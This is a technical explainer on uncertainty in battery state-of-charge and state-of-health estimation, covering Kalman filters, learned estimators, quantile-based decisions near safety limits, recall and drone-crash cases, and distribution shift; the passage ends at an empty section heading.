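# Uncertainty Estimates for Machine-Learned Battery States in Battery Management Systems

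## What does a battery management system estimate, and what depends on the estimates?

A battery management system (BMS) consists of the electronics and software that measure, protect and control a battery pack. Electric cars have one, and so do the large stationary batteries that store energy for the grid. The BMS has sensors for current, voltage and temperature, but no practical sensor measures how much charge the cells hold, how far they have aged or how hard the vehicle or the grid may use them in the next few seconds. The BMS repeatedly estimates these from its sensor readings. *Probabilistic machine learning for battery health diagnostics and prognostics* (Thelen, Huan and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the BMS takes new readings from every cell every one to five seconds.

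State of charge (SOC) is the charge left in a battery as a percentage of what it can hold now. Trimboli and Plett (2024), in *The Role of Battery Management in Electric Vehicles*, point out that designers choose where 0% and 100% lie. Designers never let a cell fill or empty every site in its electrodes that can hold lithium, so it is physically possible to charge a cell past "100%" or drain it below "0%". State of health (SOH) is present capacity as a percentage of the capacity when new. Some engineers define it by the growth of internal resistance instead, so two published SOH figures are not always comparable. State of power (SOP) is the greatest charge or discharge power the battery can sustain for a stated time without breaking a limit.

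Trimboli and Plett lay out the work as a loop. When the driver turns the key the BMS initialises. Then, once per measurement interval, it reads the sensors, updates SOC, updates SOH, picks the cells that need balancing and computes the power limits. At key-off it stores its data for the next start. Errors travel down this chain, and the power limit shows how. In the simplest model, a cell is a voltage source with a resistance $R$ in series, and its terminal voltage under a discharge current $i$ is

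$$v = OCV(SOC) - R\,i$$

where OCV, the open-circuit voltage, is the voltage of a cell that has rested with no current flowing. If the voltage may not fall below $v_{min}$, the largest permissible current is $(OCV - v_{min})/R$. Take a cell with an OCV of 3.7 V, a floor of 3.0 V and a resistance of 2 milliohms: it can give 350 A. If ageing has raised the resistance to 2.5 milliohms and the BMS still uses the old figure, the true limit is 280 A and the BMS permits 70 A too much. An SOC estimate that is too high has a similar effect, because the BMS then looks up too high an OCV.

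Different applications depend on the estimates for different things. The driver of an electric car mostly wants to know the energy left, which follows from SOC and capacity. A hybrid's controller mostly needs the available power, to determine whether the battery can support an acceleration or absorb braking energy. Koukosias, Tzanidakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model for Battery State Prediction towards Intelligent Energy Management*, list range prediction, power limits and charge scheduling among the decisions that rest on SOC. They note that an inaccurate value can lead to over-discharge or to premature derating, an unnecessary cut in permitted power. Range also falls as SOH falls. In the lecture notes for TU Delft's *Electric cars*, a car with a range of 150 km on a new battery has a range of 135 km at 90% SOH and 120 km at 80%.

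Other protective actions need no estimate because they depend on quantities the BMS measures directly. Ionworks' *battery management systems*, a company documentation page, gives typical thresholds. The BMS cuts power when cells exceed about 55 °C. It limits or blocks charging below a threshold between 0 °C and 10 °C, depending on the chemistry, because lithium can plate onto the electrode as metal at low temperatures. It also opens the contactors, the heavy switches that connect the pack, if the insulation between a high-voltage pack and the chassis fails.

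Balancing depends on estimates for individual cells. Cells in series carry the same current, so the first cell to run empty or full stops the whole string from discharging or charging further. Small differences in manufacture, temperature and self-discharge make the cells' charge levels diverge, and the BMS evens them out by draining or shifting charge. *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell* (Cornejo, Meyer-Schwickerath et al., 2026) compared models of individual cells with models of whole modules that used only the module's total voltage, in a grid battery built from used car cells, with 27 modules of 12 cells each. The module models overestimated SOH by 4% to 16% in 25 of the modules, and by 24% and 31% in the two modules that each contained a faulty cell. Yet they reproduced the module voltage slightly better than the cell models did, with a median error of 4.80 mV per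 cell against 4.98 mV, so a good fit to the measurements does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the hidden state.

### Counting charge, and correcting the count

The oldest way to track SOC is to add up the current, a method that engineers call coulomb counting:

$$SOC_{k+1} = SOC_k - \frac{\eta\,\Delta t}{Q}\,i_k$$

Here $i_k$ is the current at step $k$, positive on discharge, $\Delta t$ is the time between readings, $Q$ is the present capacity, and $\eta$ is an efficiency close to 1 that accounts for charge lost during charging or discharging. The method needs little computation and is very accurate over a few minutes, but every error in the measured current stays in the sum.

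Martin, Onori and Rajagopal (2022), in *Effect of State of Charge Uncertainty on Battery Energy Storage Systems*, simulated a 4.85 Ah cell with a current-sensor offset of 0.03 A, which is small next to the 4.85 A that would empty the cell in an hour. The offset adds an error of 0.03 Ah to the charge count in one hour, or 0.62% of capacity. After 24 hours without correction, the error reaches 0.72 Ah, or 14.8%. If the sensor reads discharge too low, a battery that displays 40% charge then holds only about 25%. Random noise is far less harmful because it largely cancels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 A, read once a second, leaves an error of only about 0.01% after an hour. Offsets are a well-known fault of Hall-effect sensors, which infer current from its magnetic field. Shunts, the other common type, measure the voltage across a small resistor and lose accuracy when hot.

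Two other errors don't come from the sensor. An error in the starting value persists because counting only tracks changes. Using the wrong capacity also distorts every change. For example, if the 4.85 Ah cell has aged to 80% SOH, taking out 2 Ah uses 52% of its current capacity, but a BMS that still divides by the original capacity subtracts only 41%.

A rested cell offers a way to reset the count. For most lithium-ion chemistries OCV rises steadily with SOC, so the BMS can measure the voltage, look it up on a stored curve and read off the charge. How well this works depends on the steepness of the curve. Zhao, Duncan and Howey (2015), in *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, worked with a small cell of the nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) type, in which 85% SOC corresponded to 4.025 V and 95% to 4.123 V. That is roughly 10 mV for each percentage point, so a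 voltage error of 10 mV costs about one point. (In lithium iron phosphate cells, or LFP, the curve is so flat over most of the range that the same error costs far more.)

The cell also has to be at rest, and after a load its voltage takes minutes to hours to settle. Martin and colleagues therefore made the correction gradual. Their estimator counts while current flows, and its variance $u^2$, the square of the expected error, grows with each step. At rest it moves the estimate towards the value read from the voltage by a fraction

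$$\delta = \frac{u^2}{u^2 + \sigma_V^2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the voltage reading expressed as SOC, which shrinks as the rest goes on. A poor count and a long rest give a fraction near 1; a good count and a short rest give one near 0. In their simulation of a grid battery, rests of 30 seconds between 40-minute duty cycles brought the standard deviation below 0.1% at the start of each cycle. Real cells may be less obliging. Cornejo and colleagues judged rests of about 60 seconds short for their cells, whose voltages still bore traces of the preceding load. Their battery also ran for 12.5 hours without one of the long rests that trigger its balancing.

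### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter removes the need to wait. It uses the voltage at every step, under load as well as at rest, by relying on a model of how the cell's voltage responds to current. It also carries a variance along with its estimate, which makes it the natural yardstick for any learned method that offers an uncertainty. Bolay, Mendoza-Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Nested State and Degradation Estimation of a Satellite Battery with In-flight Data*, give the equations in matrix form. For SOC alone they reduce to a few lines. The filter first predicts, by coulomb counting:

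$$\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} - \frac{\Delta t}{Q}\,i, \qquad P^- = P + q$$

$\hat{x}$ is the SOC estimate and $P$ its variance. The term $q$ is the process noise, the engineer's allowance for what goes wrong in one step of counting, so a prediction always makes the estimate less certain. The filter then corrects:

$$K = \frac{P^- c}{c^2 P^- + r}, \qquad \hat{x}^+ = \hat{x}^- + K\,(y - \hat{y}), \qquad P^+ = (1 - Kc)\,P^-$$

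Here $y$ is the measured voltage, $\hat{y}$ is the voltage the cell model predicts at $\hat{x}^-$, $c$ is the slope of the voltage curve at that point, and $r$ is the variance of the voltage error. The Kalman gain $K$ converts the difference between the measured and predicted voltages, in millivolts, into a change in SOC.

Suppose the prediction is 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, so $P^- = 9$. Suppose also that the slope is 10 mV per point, as in the NMC cell above, and that the combined voltage error of sensor and model is 20 mV, so $r = 400$. The gain is then $90/1300$, or 0.069 points per millivolt. If the sensor reads 26 mV more than the model predicted, the filter raises its estimate by 1.8 points, to 61.8%. The variance falls to 2.8, a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the next cycle starts from these updated values.

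The filter calculates the standard deviation of 1.7 from the slope of the curve and three settings that an engineer chooses beforehand: the initial variance, $q$ and $r$. The measured voltage does not affect it. If the sensor had read 260 mV too high instead of 26, the estimate would have jumped by 18 points, but the standard deviation would still have been 1.7.

It is therefore right only if those settings and the model are right. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, state that the system must be linear and its noise Gaussian (bell-shaped). The usual derivation also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, averages zero and has known variances. A battery is not linear, because its OCV is a curved function of SOC. Engineers handle this with the extended Kalman filter, which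 replaces the curve with its tangent at each step, or the unscented Kalman filter, which passes a few sample points through the curve. Both give approximate variances. Weisman and colleagues note that when the assumptions fail, the confidence region can be too narrow or too wide to be useful, even where the estimate stays accurate.

A constant sensor error harms the estimate more than slight curvature does. Zhao and colleagues added a constant 100 mV to their cell's voltage readings and ran an extended Kalman filter that did not account for the offset. Over the next 1000 seconds of a city driving cycle, the root-mean-square error in SOC was 15.6%. A current offset of 100 mA, which is large for a 740 mAh cell, caused an error of only 2.8% because the filter kept correcting the estimate with the voltage readings. When an unscented Kalman filter estimated the offset as an additional unknown,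 the two errors fell to 0.33% and 0.43%. This method works when only one sensor is faulty. If both are, Zhao and colleagues expected that the filter probably could not identify which one had caused a mismatch.

*LiFePO4 Battery SOC Estimation under OCV-SOC Curve Error* (2024) analyzes the bias that results when the stored voltage curve is wrong. It expresses the expected squared error as the filter's variance plus the square of the average error. The filter computes only the variance. If its standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points and a bad curve shifts every estimate by 5 points, the root-mean-square error is 5.3 points, about three times the filter's standard deviation.

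Ageing causes exactly this kind of fault because it changes both capacity and resistance. A filter can track these too, but they change over months while SOC changes over minutes, so a single filter risks adjusting them in response to short-term errors. Bolay and colleagues nested two filters, the inner for SOC and the outer for ageing, and tested them on about six years of flight data from the Japanese satellite REIMEI. They also monitored the size of the correction $K(y - \hat{y})$ as a sign of whether the model was still adequate. This is a sensible check because the correction depends on the prediction error $y - \hat{y}$, which the variance formula ignores.

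### Estimators that learn from data

A Kalman filter's accuracy depends on its cell model, which is laborious to maintain because it needs a voltage curve and a set of resistances for each chemistry, each temperature and, strictly, each stage of ageing. Learned estimators replace some or all of this model with a function fitted to examples that pair recorded voltage, current and temperature with the true state. They do not need a separate equation for each way a cell can age, and they can learn effects that are hard to express in equations, such as hysteresis, the dependence of voltage on whether the cell was last charging or discharging.

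The simplest machine-learned estimators of SOH use regression on features. An engineer computes a few numbers from a stretch of charging data and fits a function from them to capacity. *State of Health Estimation and Battery Management* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the candidate features. A popular one comes from dividing the charge that enters the cell by the accompanying rise in voltage. This turns the nearly flat parts of the charging curve into peaks, whose height, area and position shift as the cell ages. Another is resistance, measured from the voltage response to a short pulse of current.

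Recurrent neural networks have become the usual choice for estimating SOC, where the recent past matters. They process the measurements in order and keep an internal memory. The two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the lighter GRU (gated recurrent unit), differ in the gates that control what the memory keeps and discards. Transformers take in a whole window of measurements at once and compute how much weight to give each one. Koukosias and colleagues cite average errors of about 0.75% and 0.85% for recent recurrent estimators, and add that most such studies rely on laboratory data. Their own baseline, an LSTM with 64 units, was trained on records from industrial LFP batteries and explained between 86.7% and 90.3% of the variation in SOC, a measure that can't be compared directly with average error.

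That baseline is also typical in producing a point estimate, a single number with no statement of its likely error. Its last layer outputs one value between 0 and 1, and training minimises the mean squared difference between this value and the true SOC. Suppose a pattern of readings occurs equally often in cells at 40% and in cells at 60%. The output that minimises the squared error is 50%, which is wrong for all of those cells, and the network returns it in the same form as an output on which all the training examples agreed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) makes the general point for SOH that the average error minimised in training does not show whether an individual prediction is reliable. Thelen and colleagues found that most machine-learning work on battery health had yet to deal with uncertainty systematically.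 A filter provides a variance, though one that rests on doubtful assumptions, and a network that replaces it often provides none.

### Where the true values come from

Training an estimator and checking its uncertainty both require true values, which are hard to obtain from a battery. For SOC, laboratories charge the cell until it is full, set SOC to 100%, and count coulombs from there with an instrument much better than the one in a car. Zhao and colleagues used such a count as the true SOC. The alternative is to let the cell rest and read SOC from its OCV, with the limits described above. In a vehicle, SOC can be checked in these ways only at a full charge or after a long stop, not during the hours of driving in between.

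The true SOH takes longer to measure because it requires a reference performance test. The test fully charges and discharges the cell under standard conditions, usually at 25 °C, because measured capacity also depends on temperature, current and voltage limits. This interrupts normal use, so a cell may be tested only a few times in its life. A data set with millions of voltage readings can therefore contain very few independent SOH values.

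The reference values are also inexact. Cornejo and colleagues checked their capacity estimates by charging and discharging eight modules slowly, at a current that would take about 25 hours to fill or empty a cell. Estimate and reference differed by 1.25 Ah on cells with a nominal capacity of 100 Ah. The difference fell to 0.55 Ah when they compared each cell only with the average of its own module, which suggests that much of it came from the current sensor shared by the module's twelve cells. The reference run used the same on-board sensors, so it could not reveal an error common to both measurements. For differences in SOC between cells, estimate and reference disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allow, but the two measurements were seven weeks apart and the cells may have drifted in that time. An uncertainty can therefore look too small because of an error in the estimate,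 an error in the reference or a change in the cells between the two measurements.

### The vocabulary of uncertainty

The error of an estimate is its distance from the true value, and it is never available to the BMS during operation. The estimator does supply an uncertainty with each estimate, and Thelen and colleagues say that this uncertainty should reliably indicate the error of that estimate.

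The fullest way to express uncertainty is a *predictive distribution*, the probabilities an estimator assigns to all possible values of the quantity. For SOC, the Kalman filter in the example above gives a bell curve centred on 61.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Other shapes are possible. For the cells that could be at 40% or at 60%, the distribution should have a peak near each value.

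A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true value with a given probability. The same bell curve gives a 90% interval for SOC of 59.1% to 64.5%. The 90% is itself an estimate and can be wrong, so intervals like this one may contain the true SOC more or less than 90% of the time.

*Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. If a laboratory compares 1000 such 90% intervals for SOC with a precise coulomb count and finds the true value inside 820 of them, the coverage is 82% and the intervals are too narrow. Weisman and colleagues distinguish coverage at single moments from coverage of a whole trajectory. For a battery in continuous use, intervals that contain the true SOC at 90% of all moments may still miss it at some point on nearly every drive.

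High coverage is easy to achieve with wide intervals. An estimator that always outputs "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, but it gives no information about the battery. Estimators are therefore also judged by *interval width*, and at equal coverage, narrower is better. For example, if two SOH estimators both cover 90% of the true values, intervals 3 points wide can distinguish a cell at 82% from one at 78%, while intervals 15 points wide would overlap.

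The last two terms describe sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty arises from noise or ambiguity in the measurements, and more training data do not remove it. If a voltage sensor has random noise of 5 mV and the curve rises by 10 mV per point of SOC, a single reading leaves SOC uncertain by about half a point. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. One of the two faulty modules that Cornejo and colleagues studied gives a clear example. The bad cell reached its voltage limits early and halted the module each time, so its eleven neighbours covered only a narrow voltage range. Their estimated capacities were less certain than those of cells elsewhere in the battery because the data did not cover the rest of the curve.

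## Why is it unsafe for a controller to act on a single number?

Most protective decisions that depend on SOC, SOH or SOP compare an estimate with a limit. For example, a controller stops the discharge when estimated SOC falls to 10%, or reduces the charging current as the estimate nears 100%. It treats the estimate as the true value, so near a limit even a small error can reverse the decision.

Overestimates and underestimates rarely have equally serious consequences. When the battery is nearly empty, overestimating SOC can leave a car without power on a motorway, while underestimating it sends the driver to a charger a few kilometres early. If the errors scatter evenly around the truth, a controller that acts on the middle of the distribution makes the more serious error as often as the less serious one.

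### The best value to act on

Suppose the true SOC is $s$ and the controller acts as if it were $a$. Each percentage point by which $a$ is too high costs $c_o$, and each point by which it is too low costs $c_u$. The controller has only a predictive distribution for $s$, so the best it can do is minimise the expected cost:

$$C(a) = c_o\,E[\max(a-s,\,0)] + c_u\,E[\max(s-a,\,0)]$$

Write $F(a)$ for the probability that the true SOC lies below $a$. Raising $a$ slightly adds $c_o$ per point whenever the true SOC is below $a$, which happens with probability $F(a)$. It saves $c_u$ per point the rest of the time. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

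$$c_o\,F(a^*) = c_u\,\bigl(1-F(a^*)\bigr) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(a^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

The best value to act on is therefore the $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$ quantile, the value that the true SOC falls below with that probability. Operations researchers know this result from the newsvendor problem, in which a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. The derivation does not assume a bell curve. If $c_u = c_o$, the fraction is one half and the best value is the median, which for a bell curve is also the point estimate. For any other ratio of $c_u$ to $c_o$, the best value depends on how wide the distribution is.

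A battery may have an estimated SOC of 12% and a cut-off at 10%, with normally distributed errors in the estimate. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the cut-off is two standard deviations below the estimate, and the chance that the battery is already below it is 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance is 25%. A controller that receives only the 12% estimate continues discharging in both cases.

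Suppose that an overestimate does ten times as much harm as an underestimate of the same size. The controller should then act on the 1/11 (9.1%) quantile, which for a bell curve lies 1.34 standard deviations below the centre. That value is about 10.7% for the more precise estimator, so the discharge may continue, but about 8.0% for the other, so the discharge should already have stopped. The discharge should stop once the standard deviation reaches about 1.5 points. Acting on 12% regardless leads to 2.4 times as much expected harm as acting on the right quantile.

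The penalty for an error does not always grow in proportion to its size. Sometimes the penalties for running below the cut-off and for stopping too early are each fixed. If the first is ten times the second, the controller should continue only while the chance of being below the cut-off is less than 1/11, or about 9%. It would therefore continue at 2.3% and stop at 25%, as before.

The ratio is an engineering judgement. At 100:1, which may still be low for an aircraft above a crowd, the value the controller should act on falls to 9.7% even for the estimator with a standard deviation of 1 point, so it should stop the discharge.

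A fixed safety margin is the usual substitute for a distribution, but it fits only one level of uncertainty. When overestimates are ten times as harmful as underestimates, a margin of 1.3 points suits the precise estimator but is too small for the less precise one. A margin of 4 points suits the less precise estimator but wastes nearly 3 points of charge with the precise one. Always lowering the estimate isn't safe either. Near a full charge, an underestimate is the dangerous error because the controller then lets regenerative braking push more charge into a battery that has no room for it. If the estimate is 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and underestimates are now ten times as harmful as overestimates, the controller should act on 99%. One distribution can supply both the low value for discharging and the high value for charging, which a single number can't do. Martin and colleagues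 note that many published SOC estimators come without uncertainty bounds.

### One voltage, many states of charge

A single SOC estimate based on an LFP cell's voltage can leave out a wide range of other possible values. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An adaptive estimation approach based on fisher information*, charged and discharged a small LFP cell over about 50 hours in each direction, slowly enough for its voltage to stay close to the OCV. They found that an OCV of 3.3 V corresponds to 28% SOC if the cell has mostly been charging, 74% if it has mostly been discharging, and 51% halfway between these two conditions.

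The spread comes from hysteresis combined with a very flat voltage curve. In the flattest stretch, at around 85% SOC during charging, one millivolt corresponds to as much as 20 percentage points of SOC, compared with a tenth of a point in the NMC cell of the previous section. Shi and colleagues simulated a 10-bit converter with a 5 V range, which rounds each voltage by up to 2.4 mV, so the BMS can infer almost nothing about SOC from a single reading in this stretch.

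A BMS that has lost its record of recent current might assign equal probability to states of charge of 28%, 51% and 74%. A point estimate would be the average, 51%. If each percentage point of overestimation does ten times as much harm as a point of underestimation, the best value to act on is 28%.

A working BMS also records the current, which reduces the ambiguity. Jöst, Palaniswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Towards robust state estimation for LFP batteries*, added a hysteresis model to three kinds of filter and simulated a grid battery that helps stabilise the mains frequency. Over 48 hours, the best filter had an error of 1.1% and an extended Kalman filter had an error of 4%. Gao and Onori (2025), in *Advancing SOC estimation in LiFePO4 batteries*, sent short current pulses through the cell and used the ratio of charge to voltage change, which has distinct peaks where the voltage is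 flat. They ran all their tests at 25 °C. These results show that good models recover much of the missing information under controlled conditions.

Errors in the field seem to be larger, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The most specific figures come from ACCURE, which sells battery analytics and so benefits if the problem looks serious. In *State of Charge (SOC) estimation errors for LFP batteries can exceed 15%*, Angenendt, ACCURE's co-founder and chief technology officer, reports that LFP systems "commonly" show errors of ±15%, with outliers above 40%, in a database covering more than 12 GWh of batteries. In the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the company reported errors of "up to" ±15% for more than 100 sites, with the same outliers. That is a much weaker claim, because it makes ±15% close to the maximum error rather than a common one. Both articles illustrate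 the problem by comparing the BMS with ACCURE's own software, which partly consists of neural networks trained on field data, so in that example, at least, the "error" is a difference between two estimates.

Independent measurements of state-of-charge error in deployed batteries are hard to find. Stanford Sustainability Accelerator's *Fast and accurate state-of-charge estimation for lithium iron phosphate batteries* reports errors of up to 30% in real LFP deployments, but it is a project description and gives no data to support the figure. A convincing study would fully charge or discharge a sample of batteries in service and compare the counted charge with the BMS reading beforehand.

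Still, errors of this size are physically plausible. In an example from ACCURE, a charge count drifts by 10 percentage points in 14 days because of a current offset of only 0.03% of the current that would empty the battery in an hour. Jöst and colleagues point out that batteries used for grid frequency regulation seldom charge fully or rest. Such a drift can therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

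For grid operators, both kinds of error cost money. ACCURE's article in Modern Power Systems describes a 75 MW battery in Texas whose BMS understated the available energy, which left 3.8 MWh unsold during a two-hour price peak. At $267 per MWh, the loss was about $1,000. The article also mentions a British operator that lost 7% to 10% of two months' revenue to penalties, which ACCURE attributes to inaccurate energy estimates. The ratio between the two costs depends on the market's rules and can change with the hourly price, so a fixed quantile would not suit such a battery all day.

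### What an average error hides

Developers usually compare estimators by their average error, which can be the same for a safe estimator and a dangerous one. Suppose one estimator is always wrong by 1 percentage point, and another is exactly right 90% of the time and wrong by 10 points the other 10%. Both have an average error of 1 point. If the cut-off is 10% and the display reads 12%, the battery holds at least 11% with the first estimator but may hold only 2% with the second. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 1 point for the first and 3.2 points for the second, but an engineer still cannot tell from it when the large errors occur.

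They tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues tested an unscented Kalman filter on their LFP cell under progressively harder conditions:

| Condition | Root-mean-square error | Largest error after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Full SOC range, 25 °C | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 20–80% SOC only, 25 °C | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 20–80% SOC, current offset of 0.05 A | 15.4% | 26.4% |
| 20–80% SOC, 10 °C, filter settings from 25 °C | 28.1% | 65.4% |

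(The first column includes the period in which the filter was still recovering from a deliberately wrong starting value. In the second test it took 2.7 hours to get within 10 points of the truth.)

If a test set contained 95% of hours like those in the first row and 5% like those in the last, the overall root-mean-square error would be 7.4%, but that figure would not describe any individual car. The estimate would be much more accurate for a car in a mild climate, while for one parked outside in winter it could be wrong by tens of percentage points on every trip. The mix of conditions in use may also differ from the mix in the test. With the current offset, the largest errors were overestimates, which are more harmful than underestimates when the battery is nearly empty.

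These results probably exaggerate how weak filters are in general. Shi and colleagues were proposing a rival method, whose error stayed below 6.3% in all four tests once it had converged. The filter they compared it with used one voltage curve averaged over charging and discharging, and resistances measured only at 25 °C. An offset of 0.05 A is also large for a 1.2 Ah cell. But a well-tuned filter or network can fail the same way, with small errors in the conditions its designers measured and large errors elsewhere. Koukosias and colleagues cite average errors below 1% for recurrent networks, but these averages do not rule out such failures.

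### What wrong estimates do to batteries and vehicles

An SOC estimate that is too low lets a charger or regenerative braking overcharge the cells, which breaks down the electrolyte and produces heat and gas. An estimate that is too high can lead to over-discharge, in which the copper foil inside the cell starts to dissolve. The copper can later settle elsewhere and cause a short circuit. The safe charging current falls as a cell fills and ages, so a controller that underestimates SOC or overestimates SOH may charge too fast. This can cause lithium plating, which occurs when lithium reaches the graphite electrode faster than the graphite can absorb it. Plating permanently removes lithium from use, and severe deposits can start a fire.

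A Ford recall shows how one wrong SOH value can cause several of these problems. Carscoops' *Ford Recalls Mustang Mach-E Because A Battery Repair Can Make Things Worse* (2026) describes 86 electric cars with LFP batteries in which mechanics had replaced the battery controller. The new controller started with an SOH of 100% instead of the battery's actual value. Ford warned that the car could then display too much charge, limit its power unexpectedly and finally lose drive, and that lithium plating could build up with repeated fast charging. The display fault is the wrong-capacity error from the previous section. If the true SOH is 90%, the display still shows 10% when the battery is empty.

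The fault came from a default value in the software, not a learned estimator, but it is still a good example of missing uncertainty. After the repair, the controller had no information about the battery's age, yet its SOH value was 100%, the same as for a new battery. A wide distribution for SOH could have represented that lack of information, and the controller could have charged cautiously until it had measured the capacity. Ford's *2023-2026 Mustang Mach-E*, a message to service staff, prescribed a procedure that makes the controller relearn the battery's capacity. Ford knew of no crashes, injuries, fires or field reports tied to the fault.

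A battery recall is not always evidence of a bad estimate. Toyota recalled 8,521 C-HR cars because regenerative braking could overcharge a nearly full battery, after which the drive system could shut down. Electrek (2026) attributes this to a programming error in the software that should limit the charge. In Nissan's recall of 25,704 LEAF cars, a battery fault may have caused the unstable estimate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V700* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, gives Nissan's preliminary finding that excessive lithium deposits raise the cells' resistance and can make SOC fluctuate. Fast charging can then heat the battery rapidly and set it on fire. Nissan's new software monitors for these fluctuations as a warning sign.

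The best-documented accidents from a wrong SOC involve drones. In September 2018 an emergency-services crew flew a DJI Matrice 210, a quadcopter of about 6 kg, over Tilbury Docks in Essex. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch analysed the flight data in *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) and found that both batteries showed 100% at the start but measured only 22.5 V, compared with 26.3 V for a full battery. Nine seconds before the flight ended, the voltage had dropped to about 18 V, but the batteries still showed 77%. Three seconds later the aircraft began an automatic landing, but it lost power 20 m above the ground and fell.

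The batteries used coulomb counting, so again no learned estimator was involved. During long storage, the counter registered a tiny false current and added it up as charge. When the crew charged the batteries, the process stopped once the count reached 100%, although the cells were only partly full. The software could correct the count from the OCV, but the battery maker's default setting disabled this correction. DJI had left it off because it expected the false current to be small.

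The same fault brought down three more of these drones in Britain that year. One was hovering 260 feet above Manchester city centre, with the display showing 12 minutes of flight time left, when it began an automatic landing. It lost all power less than 2.5 seconds later (AAIB, 2019). Another, in Ledbury, fell from 4 m while its batteries showed 75% (AAIB, 2019). None of the falling aircraft hit anyone.

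### Do voltage and temperature cut-offs make the estimate harmless?

A sceptic could argue that a wrong SOC may inconvenience the driver but cannot damage the battery, because the cut-offs on measured temperature and voltage (2.0 V and 3.65 V for the LFP cells that Gao and Onori used) still work.

Voltage cut-offs largely protect cells from overcharge and over-discharge even when the SOC estimate is wrong. When a cell reaches its 3.65 V limit during charging, a working cut-off stops the current whatever the SOC display shows. But the cut-off needs a correct voltage reading for every cell. If it shares a sensor with the SOC estimator, one faulty sensor can make both fail.

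Plating is different because it can happen within the permitted voltages. The terminal voltage is the difference between the two electrodes' potentials, but plating depends on the potential of the negative electrode alone. A cold-charging limit prevents some plating. At ordinary temperatures, the safe current still depends on SOC and age, which the BMS must estimate. In Ford's case, the plating risk came from a wrong SOH estimate, and a voltage ceiling would not have removed it.

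A cut-off also can't prevent a sudden loss of power, because it protects the cells by disconnecting them. In the Tilbury crash, the low-voltage protection responded too late to allow a landing, and the AAIB concluded that its threshold was too low.

Raising the threshold creates another problem, because voltage sags under load. The cell from the previous section has a resistance of 2 milliohms and a floor of 3.0 V. It reaches that floor at an OCV of 3.56 V when supplying 280 A, but at an OCV of 3.10 V when supplying 50 A. A threshold high enough to give early warning in gentle use would therefore trip during hard acceleration. LFP cells give even less warning, because their voltage barely changes until about the last 9% of charge.

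Unnecessary cut-offs are dangerous too. In Compliance reported that Volkswagen recalled its e-Golf because oversensitive diagnostics could mistake a brief current surge for a critical battery fault, shut down the battery and stall the car. In Jersey in 2017, an earlier firmware fault in a Matrice 210 treated the battery level as too low regardless of its actual value, and stopped all four motors with 12 minutes of flight time on the display. According to the AAIB, the motors restarted about a second later, too late to prevent the crash. In an aircraft, the cost $c_u$ of an underestimate can be as high as that of an overestimate if the response is to cut the power, but it is much lower if the response is to return home.

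After the 2018 crashes, DJI corrected the battery software and gave the flight controller its own SOC estimate. At the charge levels for returning home or landing, the aircraft now compares this estimate with the battery's, and it returns or lands if they differ by more than 10%. The difference is a crude measure of uncertainty, and acting on it gives the drone a chance to land while it still has power.

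## Why do a learned estimator's errors change in use?

A learned estimator's errors change because the data it receives in use differ from the data used to train it, a problem called distribution shift. Training minimises the average error on recorded examples, which does little to control the error in conditions that the examples leave out. Where the measurements are ambiguous, training also biases the estimator towards the state that was most common among the examples. The same software can therefore be accurate in the laboratory and wrong by many percentage points in a car.

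### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the inputs, such as a window of voltage, current and temperature readings, and $y$ for the true state. The probability of meeting a given pair can be split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

A shift can change the inputs $p(x)$, the mix of states $p(y)$, or the relation between the two.

If temperature is one of the network's inputs, cold weather can give it readings outside its training data. A network trained only on cells between 25 °C and 45 °C has to extrapolate for a car parked at −10 °C. If temperature isn't an input, cold changes the relation between the inputs and SOC, so the same voltage and current correspond to a different SOC. For example, if cold raises a cell's resistance from 2 to 3 milliohms, the voltage at 100 A drops by an extra 100 mV, which in the NMC cell of the first section looks like 10 percentage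 points less charge.

A new charging protocol also changes the inputs. Zhao and Træholt (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles*, compared laboratory tests with records from electric cars in service. The median charge in the cars started at 38% SOC and ended at 96%. An SOH estimator that needs the charging curve below 38% SOC would not have that data for about half of these charges.

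A learned estimator's errors can change as a fleet ages, even if the sensors and the physics stay the same, because the mix of battery states changes. Suppose the training cells have an average SOH of 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Features computed from a charge indicate each cell's SOH with an independent error of 3 points. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then halfway between the indicated value and 95%. Years later, the fleet's average SOH is 80%, and the features indicate 80% on average, but the estimates average 87.5%. Intervals of ±3.5 points contained 90% of the true values in the young fleet but contain about 3% in the old one. More informative features reduce the problem. If their error is 1 point, the average overestimate falls from 7.5 points to 1.5.

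The relation between sensor readings and battery state changes with the chemistry. At 3.3 V, a rested LFP cell may be about half full, while a typical NMC cell is nearly empty. A drifting sensor also changes the relation, because the same state now produces a different reading. So does a new ageing mechanism. These shifts often occur together, for example in a car's eighth winter, when the battery is colder and older than the training cells.

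### Path-dependent ageing and the knee

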